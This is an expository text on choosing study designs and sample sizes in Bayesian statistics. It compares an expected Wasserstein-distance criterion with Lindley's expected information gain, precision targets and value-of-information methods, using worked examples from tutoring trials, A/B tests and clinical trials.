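The number of runs a planner needs depends on how precisely the average distance must be estimated. In this trial, the distances have a standard deviation of 0.074 across runs, so the average of M runs has a standard error of 0.074/√M. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.002. Reducing it to 1% of the average takes about 3,100 runs, which a laptop finishes almost instantly when the prior and the data are normal.

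Comparing similar designs is harder. Expected learning is only about 0.004 higher with 55 pupils per arm than with 50, and a thousand independent runs of each could easily put them in the wrong order. Reusing the same random draws for both designs helps, because most of the random error then cancels when the planner subtracts one average from the other.

The designs can differ in more than size. *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (Tarek, 2026) gives the example of choosing when to take blood samples from patients to learn how fast their bodies absorb and eliminate a drug. Everyone already expects the drug to be gone after two days. Samples taken then would confirm this and leave beliefs about the two rates almost unchanged, so the design would score close to zero however many patients took part. Samples from the first 24 hours would score well, because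 different rates produce very different concentrations in that period.

Tarek also points out that the average is reliable only if the statistical model is right and the prior is not too far off. Ideally the planner would average over the data that the true effect will generate, but nobody knows the true effect, so the planner uses the prior predictive distribution instead. If either condition fails, the planner is averaging over datasets that the study is unlikely to produce.

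### A formula for the normal case

When the prior and the data are both normal, the planner can calculate the average *squared* distance exactly, without simulation. The squared W2 distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, and the average of each term is easy to calculate.

The part from the mean is (μ1 − μ0)². As Augenblick and Rabin's result implies, its average equals the expected fall in variance, which is σ0² − σ1². The part from the standard deviation is (σ0 − σ1)², and it needs no averaging because it is the same for every dataset. Adding the two gives

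E[W2²] = σ0² − σ1² + (σ0 − σ1)² = 2σ0(σ0 − σ1).

So the expected squared shift is twice the prior standard deviation times the amount by which the study will reduce that standard deviation. It does not depend on the prior mean. An enthusiast with the prior N(0.5, 0.2) and a pessimist with the prior N(−0.1, 0.2) would each expect to learn as much from the tutoring trial as someone with the prior N(0.2, 0.2), provided that each forecasts the data from their own beliefs.

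Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia (2026), in *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria*, proved the general version for studies of several unknown quantities at once. It applies when the data depend linearly on the unknowns and everything is normal. With C0 and C1 for the covariance matrices of the prior and the posterior, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries,

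E[W2²] = 2 tr(C0) − 2 tr((C0^½ C1 C0^½)^½).

With a single unknown, the matrices are σ0² and σ1², and the expression becomes 2σ0(σ0 − σ1). If a trial measures tutoring's effects on both test scores and attendance, and beliefs about the two effects are independent before and after, the expression is the sum of 2σ0(σ0 − σ1) for each effect. This total depends on the units, so recording attendance in hours instead of days gives it much more weight.

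The square root of the average squared distance is always somewhat larger than the average distance from the simulation, because squaring gives extra weight to the datasets that move beliefs most. Under a normal prior, the simulated average is between 80% and 96% of the root, so the formula gives a planner a quick and fairly close upper bound. For the tutoring trial, the two compare as follows.

| Pupils per arm | Least possible W2 | Expected W2² | Square root of expected W2² | Expected W2 | Share of expected W2² from the mean |
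|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 96% |
| 50 | 0.059 | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.134 | 85% |
| 200 | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.210 | 0.192 | 72% |
| Unlimited | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.283 | 0.271 | 50% |

Most of the shift in beliefs expected from a small trial comes from movement in the mean. Even when everyone starts with the same prior, this movement accounts for 85% of the 50-pupil trial's expected squared shift. Mikhaeil and Green write that if everyone has the same prior and the data come in as expected, the score will reflect only a decrease in uncertainty. That is true only if the result lands exactly on the prior mean, which nobody can count on. The reduction in uncertainty contributes half of the expected squared shift only when the trial is so large that it removes all uncertainty.

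The last row also shows the ceiling. Even a perfect study has an expected squared shift of at most 2σ0², so the root is at most √2, or 1.41, prior standard deviations. Each extra pupil adds less to the squared score than the one before. A trial with 150 pupils per arm reaches half of the ceiling for the squared score, but reaching 90% takes 4,950 per arm. Expected learning keeps rising with n, so unlike a power target, it doesn't determine a sample size. The planner has to consider the cost per pupil or decide how much learning is enough.

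The score is much more sensitive to the prior's width. If the researchers had started with N(0.2, 0.4) instead, the root for the 50-pupil trial would be 0.42, well above the 0.283 for a trial of unlimited size under the narrower prior. A grant applicant could therefore raise the score more by claiming to know little than by offering to recruit more people. A funder who uses the score would need to set the prior independently of the applicants and use the same one for all proposals on the same question.

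The first lawn-sign experiment is a convenient test of the formula because its result is known. Its prior and standard error give a root of 5.8 percentage points, so expected learning was at most 5.8 points and, by the 80% rule, at least 4.6. The actual learning was 4.0 points, somewhat less than someone with that prior should have expected, but within the ordinary range of chance. The bound also implies that the prior had a standard deviation of at least 4.1 points (5.8 divided by 1.41), which is a lot of uncertainty about the effect of a few signs on an election.

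Helin and colleagues average the squared distance, whereas the seven-step procedure averages the distance itself. In the normal model, both averages rise with n, so they rank sample sizes the same way under a given prior. In other models, squaring has an advantage. If adding random noise to one study's data can imitate the data of another, the first study is at least as informative and shouldn't score lower. Helin and colleagues show that the average squared distance meets this condition when the unknown quantity has finitely many possible values, a guarantee that the unsquared average lacks.

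### When beliefs are not normal

People's beliefs about an effect are often lopsided or stop abruptly at zero, like those of the reader who thinks citizenship can't hurt. The seven steps stay the same, but steps 3 and 4 need more computation.

A common way to do step 3 is to represent the prior by several thousand random draws. For each simulated dataset, the computer weights each draw in proportion to the likelihood of the data under that value, and the weighted draws represent the posterior. This suits W2, which gives a meaningful distance between two sets of draws even when they share no values.

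For a single unknown, the formula with F⁻¹ and G⁻¹ makes step 4 easy. The computer takes equal numbers of draws from the prior and the posterior, sorts each set, pairs the draws in order from smallest to largest, averages the squared gaps, and takes the square root. If the prior draws were 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and the posterior draws were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the gaps would be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and W2 would be 0.14. A real calculation would use thousands of draws.

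The shape of the prior can change the score noticeably. Mikhaeil and Green repeated the first lawn-sign calculation with a prior that allowed only positive effects, most of them small. The score was lower because this prior had already ruled out the negative effects that the data would otherwise have made less plausible.

With several unknowns, the draws have no single sort order, so the computer has to search for the matching with the lowest total cost. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Its variables are the amounts of probability to move from each prior draw to each posterior draw, and its constraints are that the right amount leaves every prior draw and arrives at every posterior draw. Free software such as the R package *transport*, which Mikhaeil and Green recommend, solves such problems.

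This method requires solving one linear program for each simulated dataset, perhaps thousands for each design. *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (Kerrigan, Naesseth and Rainforth, 2025) calls the same criterion "target transport dependence" and shows how to approximate the average with a single program. The planner simulates one set of pairs in which each dataset is generated from the effect it is paired with, and another in which effects and datasets are independent. The program then finds the way to turn one set into the other with the smallest total change, weighting changes to data much more heavily than changes to effects. It therefore matches pairs whose data are nearly the same and changes only the effects, which turns the posterior into the prior for each dataset. As the weight on effects goes to zero relative to the weight on data, the rescaled total approaches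 the expected distance.

Estimates from simulated draws contain two kinds of error, one of which is random. Helin and colleagues measured the random error in an example with a known answer, replacing a normal prior with between 10 and about 40,000 draws. They used a simpler version of W2 that averages distances without squaring them. The error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes about four times as many draws.

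The other error is a bias that Kerrigan and colleagues note: distances between finite samples tend to be too large, by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. Two random samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so even a study from which nothing could be learned would get a score above zero. The bias matters most when a planner is deciding whether to run a weak study at all. To compare designs fairly, the planner should use the same number of draws for each and check that the ranking stays the same when that number increases.

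Planners already have well-tested software for the older criterion, expected information gain, and may wonder whether W2 is worth the extra work. In the engineering examples in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration* (2026), the two criteria scored the possible designs largely alike, and the best design under one was close to the best under the other.

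## Choosing a study by expected information or precision

The older criterion, expected information gain, comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). Lindley considered experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". He proposed judging them by how much uncertainty their data should remove, and he took his measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication.

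### Entropy and additivity

Shannon's measure, entropy, is a kind of average surprise. If someone gave an event probability p and it happens, the surprise is −ln p, which is zero for a certainty and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Entropy is the surprise a person should expect:

H = −Σ p ln p.

The entropy of someone's beliefs about two possible outcomes is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, if they think the outcomes are equally likely, and 0.33 nats if they are 90% sure of one of them. The nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Computer scientists prefer bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

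For a continuous quantity an integral replaces the sum, and the entropy of N(m, s) comes to ln s + 1.42. In the tutoring trial with 50 pupils per arm, entropy falls from −0.19 to −0.54. The negative values mean nothing in themselves, because they depend on the units of the test score, but the fall of 0.35 is the same in any units. For a normal prior and posterior the fall is always

ln σ0 − ln σ1 = ln(σ0/σ1).

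A study yields one bit of information when it halves the standard deviation of beliefs, which takes 150 pupils per arm in the tutoring trial. Two bits take 750 pupils per arm, and three take 3,150. Unlike the expected shift in W2, the number of bits has no upper limit.

Lindley required information to be additive. If researchers collect data in two batches, the information from the first plus the further information from the second must equal the information from both together. Reductions in entropy meet this requirement because the entropy after the first batch cancels out of the sum. According to Mikhaeil and Green, no other measure has this property, apart from changes of scale and given a mild continuity condition. If researchers split a trial with 100 pupils per arm into two halves, the first half yields 0.35 nats, the second a further 0.20, and the whole trial 0.55. The second half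 adds less because it repeats some of what the first established. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, list such diminishing returns among the measure's general properties.

W2 isn't additive. The W2 scores of the four lawn-sign experiments add up to 5.4 percentage points, but the distance from the original prior to the final posterior is only 4.6, because some of the later results moved the mean back. The falls in entropy, calculated from the experiments' standard errors, are 1.13, 0.04, 0.69 and 0.04 nats, which add up to 1.90, exactly the total fall from the original prior to the final posterior.

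### Two measures with the same average

A different way to score a result is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to the posterior:

KL = ∫ p(θ | y) ln [p(θ | y) / p(θ)] dθ.

This measure of the shift in beliefs is zero if the data leave them unchanged and positive otherwise, but the reduction in entropy can be negative because some results make people less certain.

For a single result the two measures can disagree badly. Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, imagine five rival hypotheses, a favourite with probability 0.6 and four others with 0.1 each, and several findings that an experiment might produce. The scores of three of these findings, in nats, are:

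| Finding | New probabilities | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the favourite | 0.9 for the favourite, 0.025 for each of the others | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Puts all five level | 0.2 each | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| Replaces the favourite with a rival | 0.6 for the rival, 0.1 for each of the others | 0 | 0.90 |

The finding that overturns the field's favourite hypothesis produces the largest KL divergence between the prior and the posterior, but it leaves entropy unchanged because it only rearranges the same five probabilities among the hypotheses.

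Averaged over the prior predictive distribution, though, the two measures are equal. To see why, split the logarithm in the KL formula into ln p(θ | y) and −ln p(θ). The first part averages to minus the expected entropy of the posterior. In the second part, ln p(θ) doesn't depend on the data, so averaging over datasets only replaces the posterior by the average posterior. That average is the prior, so the second part becomes the entropy of the prior. Hence

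expected KL = H(prior) − expected H(posterior).

This common value is the expected information gain. In their review *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) also identify it with the mutual information between the data and the unknown quantity, which is Shannon's measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average.

The normal case makes a good check. For normal distributions,

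KL = ½[(μ1 − μ0)²/σ0² + σ1²/σ0² − 1] + ln(σ0/σ1).

The KL divergence is 0.38 if the 50-pupil trial finds a difference of 0.5, and 0.10 if it finds 0.2, which leaves the mean unchanged. Augenblick and Rabin's result implies that (μ1 − μ0)² equals σ0² − σ1² on average, so the terms in the square brackets cancel and the expected divergence is ln(σ0/σ1). For this trial that is 0.35, the same as the expected fall in entropy.

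### Does the measure ignore shifts in the mean?

Mikhaeil and Green reject Lindley's measure mainly because it does not depend on the mean. In their examples, a study that moves beliefs from N(0, 10) to N(5, 5) and one that moves them to N(3, 5) both score ln 2, or 0.69, even though the first moves the mean much further. (They print the normal formula with its sign reversed, but their worked values are right.) Their objection is correct when the fall in entropy is used to score finished studies, since a study that replaced a confident belief with an equally confident opposite one would score zero.

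The complaint fails for a planned study if the same prior both forecasts the data and takes the update. The expected fall in entropy is then also the expected KL divergence, which does count shifts in the mean. For the tutoring trial the expected information, in nats, divides up like this:

| Pupils per arm | Expected information | Part from shifts in the mean | Part from the change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
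| 10 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 0.347 | 0.250 | 0.097 |
| 200 | 0.805 | 0.400 | 0.405 |

Calculating ln(σ0/σ1) doesn't require the middle column, but the result still reflects it, because in the normal model the studies that will narrow beliefs most are also the ones likely to move their centre most. The expected squared W2 distance also depends only on σ0 and σ1, and rises as σ1 falls. For one unknown quantity with one normal prior, Lindley's criterion and Mikhaeil and Green's therefore rank any set of designs in the same order.

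If the person forecasting the data and the people updating on it have different priors, the equality fails and the complaint applies again. Suppose the sceptic with the prior N(0, 0.2) forecasts the 50-pupil trial's data and everyone else updates from N(0.2, 0.2). The expected fall in the others' entropy is still 0.35, but their expected KL divergence rises to 0.47 because the sceptic expects the results to lower the others' mean. A funder who wants to count that correction could use KL divergence and would not need W2.

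Even where the rankings agree, the scores differ in which changes count as equal amounts of learning. Information depends on the ratio of σ0 to σ1. Narrowing beliefs from a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.1 therefore yields 0.69 nats, and so does narrowing them from 0.02 to 0.01, though a school district might care only about the first. Huan and colleagues point out that changing the units does not affect the information score. Recording attendance in hours instead of days, for example, changes a trial's W2 score but not its information in nats.

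The planner still has to decide what they want information about. The 50-pupil trial should yield 0.35 nats about the average effect of tutoring, but only 0.005 about how far one newly tutored pupil will outscore one who had ordinary lessons, because most of that gap comes from differences between pupils. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that when observations are independent given the unknown quantity, the data cannot provide more information about a future observation than about the quantity itself. The choice of target can also change which design is best. In an example from Huan and colleagues, a planner has one sensor to place near a substance drifting from an unknown source, and the best location depends on whether the goal is to find the source or to predict the concentration at a particular spot later.

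### Planning for precision

Many applied researchers directly specify how precise they want the answer to be instead of using entropy. They choose the smallest n for which the posterior standard deviation, or the length of a 95% interval, is below a limit. If the school district wants to know the effect of tutoring to within 0.1 with 95% probability, the posterior standard deviation has to be at most 0.051, which takes 719 pupils per arm. Without the prior, which carries as much information as 50 pupils per arm, it would take 769.

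For a single normally distributed unknown, a precision target is equivalent to an information target. When a study has several unknowns, the two targets can favor different designs. Huan and colleagues explain that in linear models with normal errors, maximizing expected information means minimizing the determinant of the posterior covariance matrix, which reflects the volume of the region where the unknowns probably lie. Statisticians call this D-optimality. A-optimality instead minimizes the sum of the posterior variances, so the design it favors depends on the units of each unknown.

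If the spread of pupils' scores is uncertain, or if the data are counts, precision depends on the results, so the planner can't know it in advance. Planners usually choose n so that the posterior variance, averaged over the prior predictive distribution, is below the limit.

Martin and Elster (2020), in *The variation of the posterior variance and Bayesian sample size determination*, tested this rule on goal counts from 5,784 international football matches. They aimed to estimate the average number of goals per match with a posterior standard deviation below 0.3. They tried many priors, drew 1,000 random samples of matches for each, and counted how often the samples met this limit. Except for priors so narrow that almost any sample would meet it, the success rate rose above 60% only when the prior mean was higher than the true average of 2.71.

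For example, an analyst whose prior for goals per match has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 needs 18 matches under the average rule. If matches actually average 2.71 goals, which is close to the analyst's guess, a sample of 18 will meet the limit only about one time in three. The variance in this model rises with the average number of goals, and the rule leaves no margin for that increase.

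Martin and Elster's remedy is to require the average posterior variance plus two standard deviations to be below the limit, where the standard deviation measures how much the posterior variance varies between simulated datasets. The same analyst then needs 28 matches, which would almost always be enough. In their tests the success rate exceeded 95% for many priors. Their rule can require much more data. With one prior, estimating the typical length of a pop song to within a standard deviation of 20 seconds took 24 songs under the average rule and 49 under theirs. Their rule also makes n grow as the prior gets vaguer, whereas n hardly grows under the average rule. A cautious planner can therefore get a larger sample by widening the prior.

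Researchers who can keep collecting data have the simpler option of stopping when the interval is short enough. Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, simulated this rule with a fair coin, stopping when the 95% interval for the chance of heads was 0.08 wide, which took about 600 tosses. The aim was to decide whether the chance lay between 0.45 and 0.55, which counted as fair for practical purposes. In 62% of the runs, the final interval straddled one of those boundaries, so the result was inconclusive. An interval that extends 0.04 either side of the estimate fits inside the range only if the estimate is within 0.01 of 0.5, and chance alone usually moves it further away than that. A planner who sets a precision target therefore has to check separately that it is precise enough for the question. When Kazin required both a short interval and a conclusive result before stopping,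 the inconclusive share fell to 2% and the median run needed only 5% more tosses.

### An average inside an average

Outside the normal model, expected information rarely has a formula, and it can be sensitive to details of the prior. Cook's *How much do you expect to learn from that experiment?* compares two priors that both put half their probability between −1 and 1. The expected information from one observation with a standard deviation of 1 is 0.58 under a normal prior and 1.20 under a Cauchy prior, which gives far more weight to extreme values.

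To estimate the expected information by simulation, the planner draws an effect and then a dataset, as for any forecast, but keeps both. The score for each pair is

ln p(y | θ) − ln p(y).

A planner can estimate the expected information from a study by simulating many pairs of an effect and a dataset, scoring each pair, and averaging the scores. The score is the log probability of the data given the effect, minus the log of the data's average probability over the whole prior. In the tutoring trial, an effect of 0.31 with an observed difference of 0.12 scores −0.06, and an effect of 0.45 with a difference of 0.6 scores 1.07. Over many pairs the average settles at 0.35. The likelihood gives the first term directly, but in most models the planner can only estimate the second by drawing many more effects for every simulated dataset. A thousand datasets with a thousand draws each take a million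 evaluations of the likelihood, and in engineering each evaluation may require a slow computer simulation.

The nesting also makes the estimated information too large on average. An estimate of p(y) from a limited number of inner draws is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors don't cancel when we take the logarithm, because it curves downward. With 100 inner draws the excess is about 0.005 nats for the 50-pupil tutoring trial and about 0.02 for the 200-pupil trial, so the bias favors the larger design. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, report that for most problems halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

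Their review covers several ways around this. If a study has only a few possible outcomes, the planner can list them and estimate the probability of each once. An old alternative, Laplace's method, fits a normal curve around the peak of the inner integrand and integrates that curve instead. It is fast, but it leaves an error that no amount of simulation removes. *Fast Bayesian experimental design* (2017) uses Laplace's approximation to decide where to take the inner draws, so that fewer of them land on effects under which the data would be very unlikely.

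Multilevel methods can remove the bias by varying the number of inner draws at random, occasionally using a very large number, and weighting the results so that the errors cancel on average. *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (2020) applies this to the slope of expected information, which an optimizer uses to determine which way to adjust the design. Rainforth and colleagues report that such methods can be as efficient as an ordinary average.

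Variational methods rely on similar datasets having similar probabilities. The planner fits one approximate formula for p(y) to all the simulated data and reuses it, so the amounts of computation needed for fitting and averaging add instead of multiplying. An imperfect formula for p(y) gives a score that is too high, and an imperfect formula for the posterior gives one that is too low, so the planner can bracket the true value by using both.

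For studies that choose each measurement based on earlier ones, researchers now often train a neural network beforehand to make the choices. In *TestBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) released an open-source toolkit for such methods and ran what they believe is the largest controlled comparison so far. No method was best on every task. On several popular test problems, a well-tuned plan that fixed every measurement in advance did surprisingly well, so planners should probably try a fixed plan first.

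Mikhaeil and Green object that Lindley's measure is difficult to compute. This is a weak reason to prefer W2, because outside the normal model expected W2 also requires a posterior for every simulated dataset, and researchers have spent decades longer developing shortcuts for Lindley's measure.

### Information as accuracy

Roche and Shogenji argue that a fall in uncertainty can't explain why a large KL divergence should count as knowledge. A finding that makes five hypotheses equally probable increases uncertainty, but no sensible journal editor would think it less worth publishing than a finding that changed nothing. They also find it insufficient to say that KL divergence measures how much beliefs have changed. The sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities and the sum of the squared changes also measure this, and the averages of these measures can rank two experiments differently.

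Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, sets minimum requirements for such a measure. It must give zero to an experiment whose data have the same distribution whatever the truth is. It must also never rank one experiment below another if adding noise to the first experiment's data could simulate the second's. Expected information meets these requirements, but so do many other measures, including some that cannot be written as prior uncertainty minus expected posterior uncertainty.

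Roche and Shogenji use accuracy to justify choosing KL divergence as the measure of information. In their approach, a forecaster receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the hypothesis that turns out to be true. When a finding replaces the favourite hypothesis with a rival, the expected penalty, calculated with the new probabilities, is 2.12 for the old probabilities and 1.23 for the new ones. The improvement of 0.90 is the KL divergence. The same holds for any finding, so expected information is the improvement in accuracy that a person should expect from the experiment.

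Up to scale, the logarithmic penalty is the only smooth penalty that depends only on the probability p given to the truth and also encourages honesty, in the sense that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe. A penalty of 1 − p does not encourage honesty. Someone who believes two hypotheses to be 80% and 20% likely has an expected penalty of 0.32 for saying so, but only 0.20 for claiming to be certain of the first. A critic can still ask why accuracy should depend only on the probability of the exact truth. If the effect of tutoring is really 0.2, confidence in 0.25 seems better than equal confidence in 0.9, but a rule based only on the probability given to 0.2 need not reflect this.

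Planning for precision addresses that objection by using a different penalty. Huan and colleagues note that if the penalty for a single best guess is its squared error, the A-optimal design, which minimizes posterior variance, also minimizes expected loss in a linear normal model.

In both cases, the improvement is only what people should expect given their own beliefs, and the actual result can make those beliefs less accurate. For example, if the true effect of tutoring is 0.2 and the 50-pupil trial finds 0.5 by chance, the KL divergence is 0.38, but the probability density people assign to the true effect falls from 2.0 to 1.6. Nobody will know that this has happened until better data arrive.

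Interpreting Lindley's measure in terms of accuracy also brings his proposal closer to decision theory than his stated aim suggests. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, José Bernardo showed in 1979 that the measure is the expected payoff from choosing which probability distribution to report when the reward is logarithmic. The payoff depends on accuracy about every possible effect of tutoring, even when the differences between effects would not change what a school district does.

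## Choosing a study by its value for a decision

When a school district is deciding whether to buy tutoring, a trial benefits it only if the results lead it to a better choice. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, built a general method for planning studies on this idea. They complained that most statisticians treated the numbers .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe." They wanted planners to estimate how much the data would add to the payoff of the best available choice, then subtract the cost of the data.

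### The value of sample information

Without a trial, the district takes whichever action has the highest expected payoff under its prior. Call that action a₀. After a trial with data y, it takes the action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior. The value of the data is the difference between the two actions, with both judged by the posterior:

value of y = max over a of E[payoff(a, θ) | y] − E[payoff(a₀, θ) | y].

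This is zero if the district still prefers a₀, and it's never negative, because a₀ remains available whatever the trial finds. Averaging it over the prior predictive distribution gives the value of sample information. Since the average posterior is the prior, the average simplifies to

E over y of {max over a of E[payoff(a, θ) | y]} − max over a of E[payoff(a, θ)].

Raiffa and Schlaifer define the net gain of sampling as this value minus the cost of the study. The best study has the largest net gain, and if every study's net gain is negative, the district should decide now. The net gain peaks at a particular sample size, whereas expected learning and expected information keep rising with n. The payoff and the cost must be in the same unit, which need not be money. For a clinic choosing between an old drug and a new one, Raiffa and Schlaifer count the payoff in patients cured.

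### Two actions and a threshold

The value has a simple formula when there are two actions, the prior and the data are normal, and the payoff is linear in the effect. Suppose that buying tutoring pays θ − c and not buying it pays nothing. The threshold c is the effect at which tutoring just repays its price. Because the payoff is linear, only the mean of the district's beliefs matters, and it should buy if that mean is above c. The value of the trial is then

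s[φ(u) − u(1 − Φ(u))], where s² = σ0² − σ1² and u = |μ0 − c|/s.

Here s is the standard deviation of the posterior mean, predicted before the trial, so it measures how far the results are likely to move the district's best guess. The distance u runs from the prior mean to the threshold, in units of s. The term φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u, and 1 − Φ(u) is the area of its tail beyond u, which is the probability that the results move the mean across the threshold and change the decision. The whole expression is the average distance by which the mean passes the threshold, counting zero whenever it stays on its original side. Subtracting u(1 − Φ(u)) removes the part of each move that only brings the mean up to the threshold. If a gain of one unit is worth k pounds across all the district's pupils, multiplying the expression by k converts it to pounds.

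In *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, Bickel (2008) credits this formula to Schlaifer and applies it to an oil company deciding whether to drill a new well. The company's beliefs about the well's profit, in millions of dollars, are N(10, 20), and it earns nothing if it doesn't drill. It can spend $2 million on a seismic survey whose readings have a correlation of 0.5 with the true profit.

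If the company cares only about average profit, the survey is worth $0.83 million, less than its $2 million price. It would reduce the standard deviation from 20 to 17.3, which makes s equal to 10 and u equal to 1. There is a 16% chance that it will lead the company not to drill, and in those cases it saves $5.3 million on average. Knowing the true profit would be worth $3.96 million, and Bickel describes two mistaken arguments for buying the survey based on the value of perfect information. One is that this value exceeds the survey's price. The other is that a survey with a correlation of 0.5 must be half as good as perfect information, and so worth about its price.

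This value depends heavily on the prior mean, which has no effect here on expected information or the expected shift in W2. If the company expected the well to break even, the same survey would be worth $3.99 million. If it expected a profit of $40 million, with the same standard deviation, the survey would be worth about $71, because almost no reading would change its decision to drill.

Small studies can also be worth disproportionately little. A survey with a fifth of the precision would be worth about $0.04 million to the original company, a twentieth as much as the more precise one. Unlike expected information, a study's value for a decision can rise slowly at first and then faster as the study grows. A planner who finds that a small trial is not worth its cost should therefore check larger ones.

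### Large shifts that change no decision

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) gives an example that distinguishes the value of news from how far it shifts belief. Someone has to decide whether to act on a hypothesis. Acting gains half a unit if the hypothesis is true and loses half a unit if it is false, so acting is the better choice if the hypothesis is more than 50% likely to be true.

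News that raises the probability from 0.49 to 0.9 changes the decision and is worth 0.4 units. News that raises it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing, because the person was going to act anyway. Yet the two shifts in belief are almost the same size, with KL divergences of 0.38 and 0.35 nats. News that raises the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 also changes the decision, but it is worth only 0.01 units because the two actions are almost equally good at 0.51.

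The zero value assumes that the person acts straight away. Frankel and Kamenica note that their measure gives the value of a piece of news in isolation, and that other news may complement it or make it redundant. A moderately unfavourable finding next year could reverse the decision of a person at 0.51 but would not change that of a person at 0.9. This matters in research because few studies settle their question.

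### Sample sizes chosen by value

Marketing and health care suit this criterion because planners in both can often state payoffs in money. The table compares sample sizes from conventional calculations with sizes chosen to maximize value minus cost.

| Study | Conventional size, per group | Size chosen by value, per group |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of a web page, 100,000 visitors | 18,468 | 2,284 |
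| Online display advertising, 1,000,000 customers | 4,782,433 | 11,391 |
| Surgery or a sling for a broken upper arm | 125 | 112 |
| Computer-based speech therapy after a stroke | 95 | 435 |
| Hydroxychloroquine for arthritis of the hand | 124 | 177 |
| Bladder testing before incontinence surgery | 205 | 202 |

The two online examples come from Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*. A company shows each version of a page to n visitors and then shows the winner to everyone else. The cost of the test is the clicks it loses by showing some visitors the worse page. Feit and Berman estimated from 2,101 earlier website tests that click rates vary between versions as N(0.68, 0.03). With V for the total number of visitors, and r for the standard deviation of individual responses divided by the prior standard deviation of each version's average, the best size is

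n = √(Vr²/4 + (3r²/4)²) − 3r²/4.

For a large audience, this is roughly r√V/2, so a hundred times as many visitors justifies a test ten times as large. The standard power formula does not include V, so the sample size it gives can exceed the number of customers that exist. With the value formula, each group gets at most a sixth of the audience.

The smaller website test picks the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the conventional test, but the company can expect 476 more clicks with the smaller test, out of about 69,500. Most of its mistakes happen when the pages are nearly equal and the choice hardly matters. For the same reason, a false positive does the company no harm if the two pages are equally good and switching is free. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* makes the same argument about medical treatments, and concludes that the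 choice should depend on average net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. The argument is weaker for a scientific claim that other researchers will build on, since a false positive may then waste their time.

The advertising result is less convincing. Feit and Berman had data on average spending only for customers who had not seen the advertisements, so they gave the two groups independent priors with the same mean and standard deviation. These priors imply that advertising typically raises or lowers average spending by about $5 per customer, when average spending is only about $10. The conventional sample size was chosen to detect a change of $0.19. Much of the gap between the two sample sizes therefore comes from the assumed size of the effect, and a more sceptical prior would require a larger test.

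In health care, a study's value depends on how many patients the decision will affect. Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*, recalculated the sample sizes of three finished British trials (rows three to five of the table). They valued each quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health, or its equivalent) at £20,000 or £30,000. From this health value they subtracted the cost of treatment, then multiplied the result by the number of future patients and subtracted the cost of the trial. They resampled the real trial data 5,000 times to estimate how each design would perform.

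The speech therapy trial would have gained most from a change in size. Existing evidence left it very unclear which treatment was better value, so a larger trial was worth paying for. It would have cost £2.82 million instead of £1.22 million, but the expected net benefit after paying for the trial would have risen from £102 million to £107.3 million. For the other two trials, changing the size raised the expected net benefit by only about 0.01%, so the conventional sizes were evidently close enough. The fracture trial would have saved more with a flexible design. If the researchers could have stopped recruiting once another pair of patients was not worth the cost, they would have needed 73 pairs on average.

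The bladder testing example adds the cost of delay. Homer, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, used a pilot trial with 222 women to plan a definitive one. They estimated that further research would be worth £30 million, but would cost £1.8 million to carry out and another £8.9 million in benefit lost while the health service waited for the answer. That left a net gain of £19 million at the best sample size, 404 women after allowing for unreturned questionnaires. A conventional calculation gave 410. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* treats delay similarly, by counting the benefit that patients get from their current treatments while a trial is running.

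When Homer and colleagues switched to another questionnaire for measuring quality of life, the option that looked better changed from testing to not testing. The value of further research doubled to £61 million, but the best sample size rose only to 416. More than half of the women in the pilot had not returned complete questionnaires, so neither estimate of that value is very reliable, but the best sample size didn't depend much on which one was right.

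### Research that serves unknown decisions

The school district can name its threshold, but a physicist or a historian usually can't say what decision a study will inform. Mikhaeil and Green object that the payoff of one decision captures only one application of what people have learned, while an essential part of knowledge is that it generalizes. Even a practical finding has many users, and their thresholds can differ. A candidate with plenty of volunteers and a candidate who has to pay for labour would need effects of different sizes to make lawn signs worthwhile, and a political scientist who wants to understand persuasion isn't deciding whether to buy signs.

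A planner can average the study's value over a range of thresholds. Raiffa and Schlaifer use a similar calculation for someone choosing among several actions whose payoffs are all linear in the effect. They show that the value of a study is then a weighted sum of two-action values, one for each threshold at which the best action changes. The same sum can represent many people with one threshold each.

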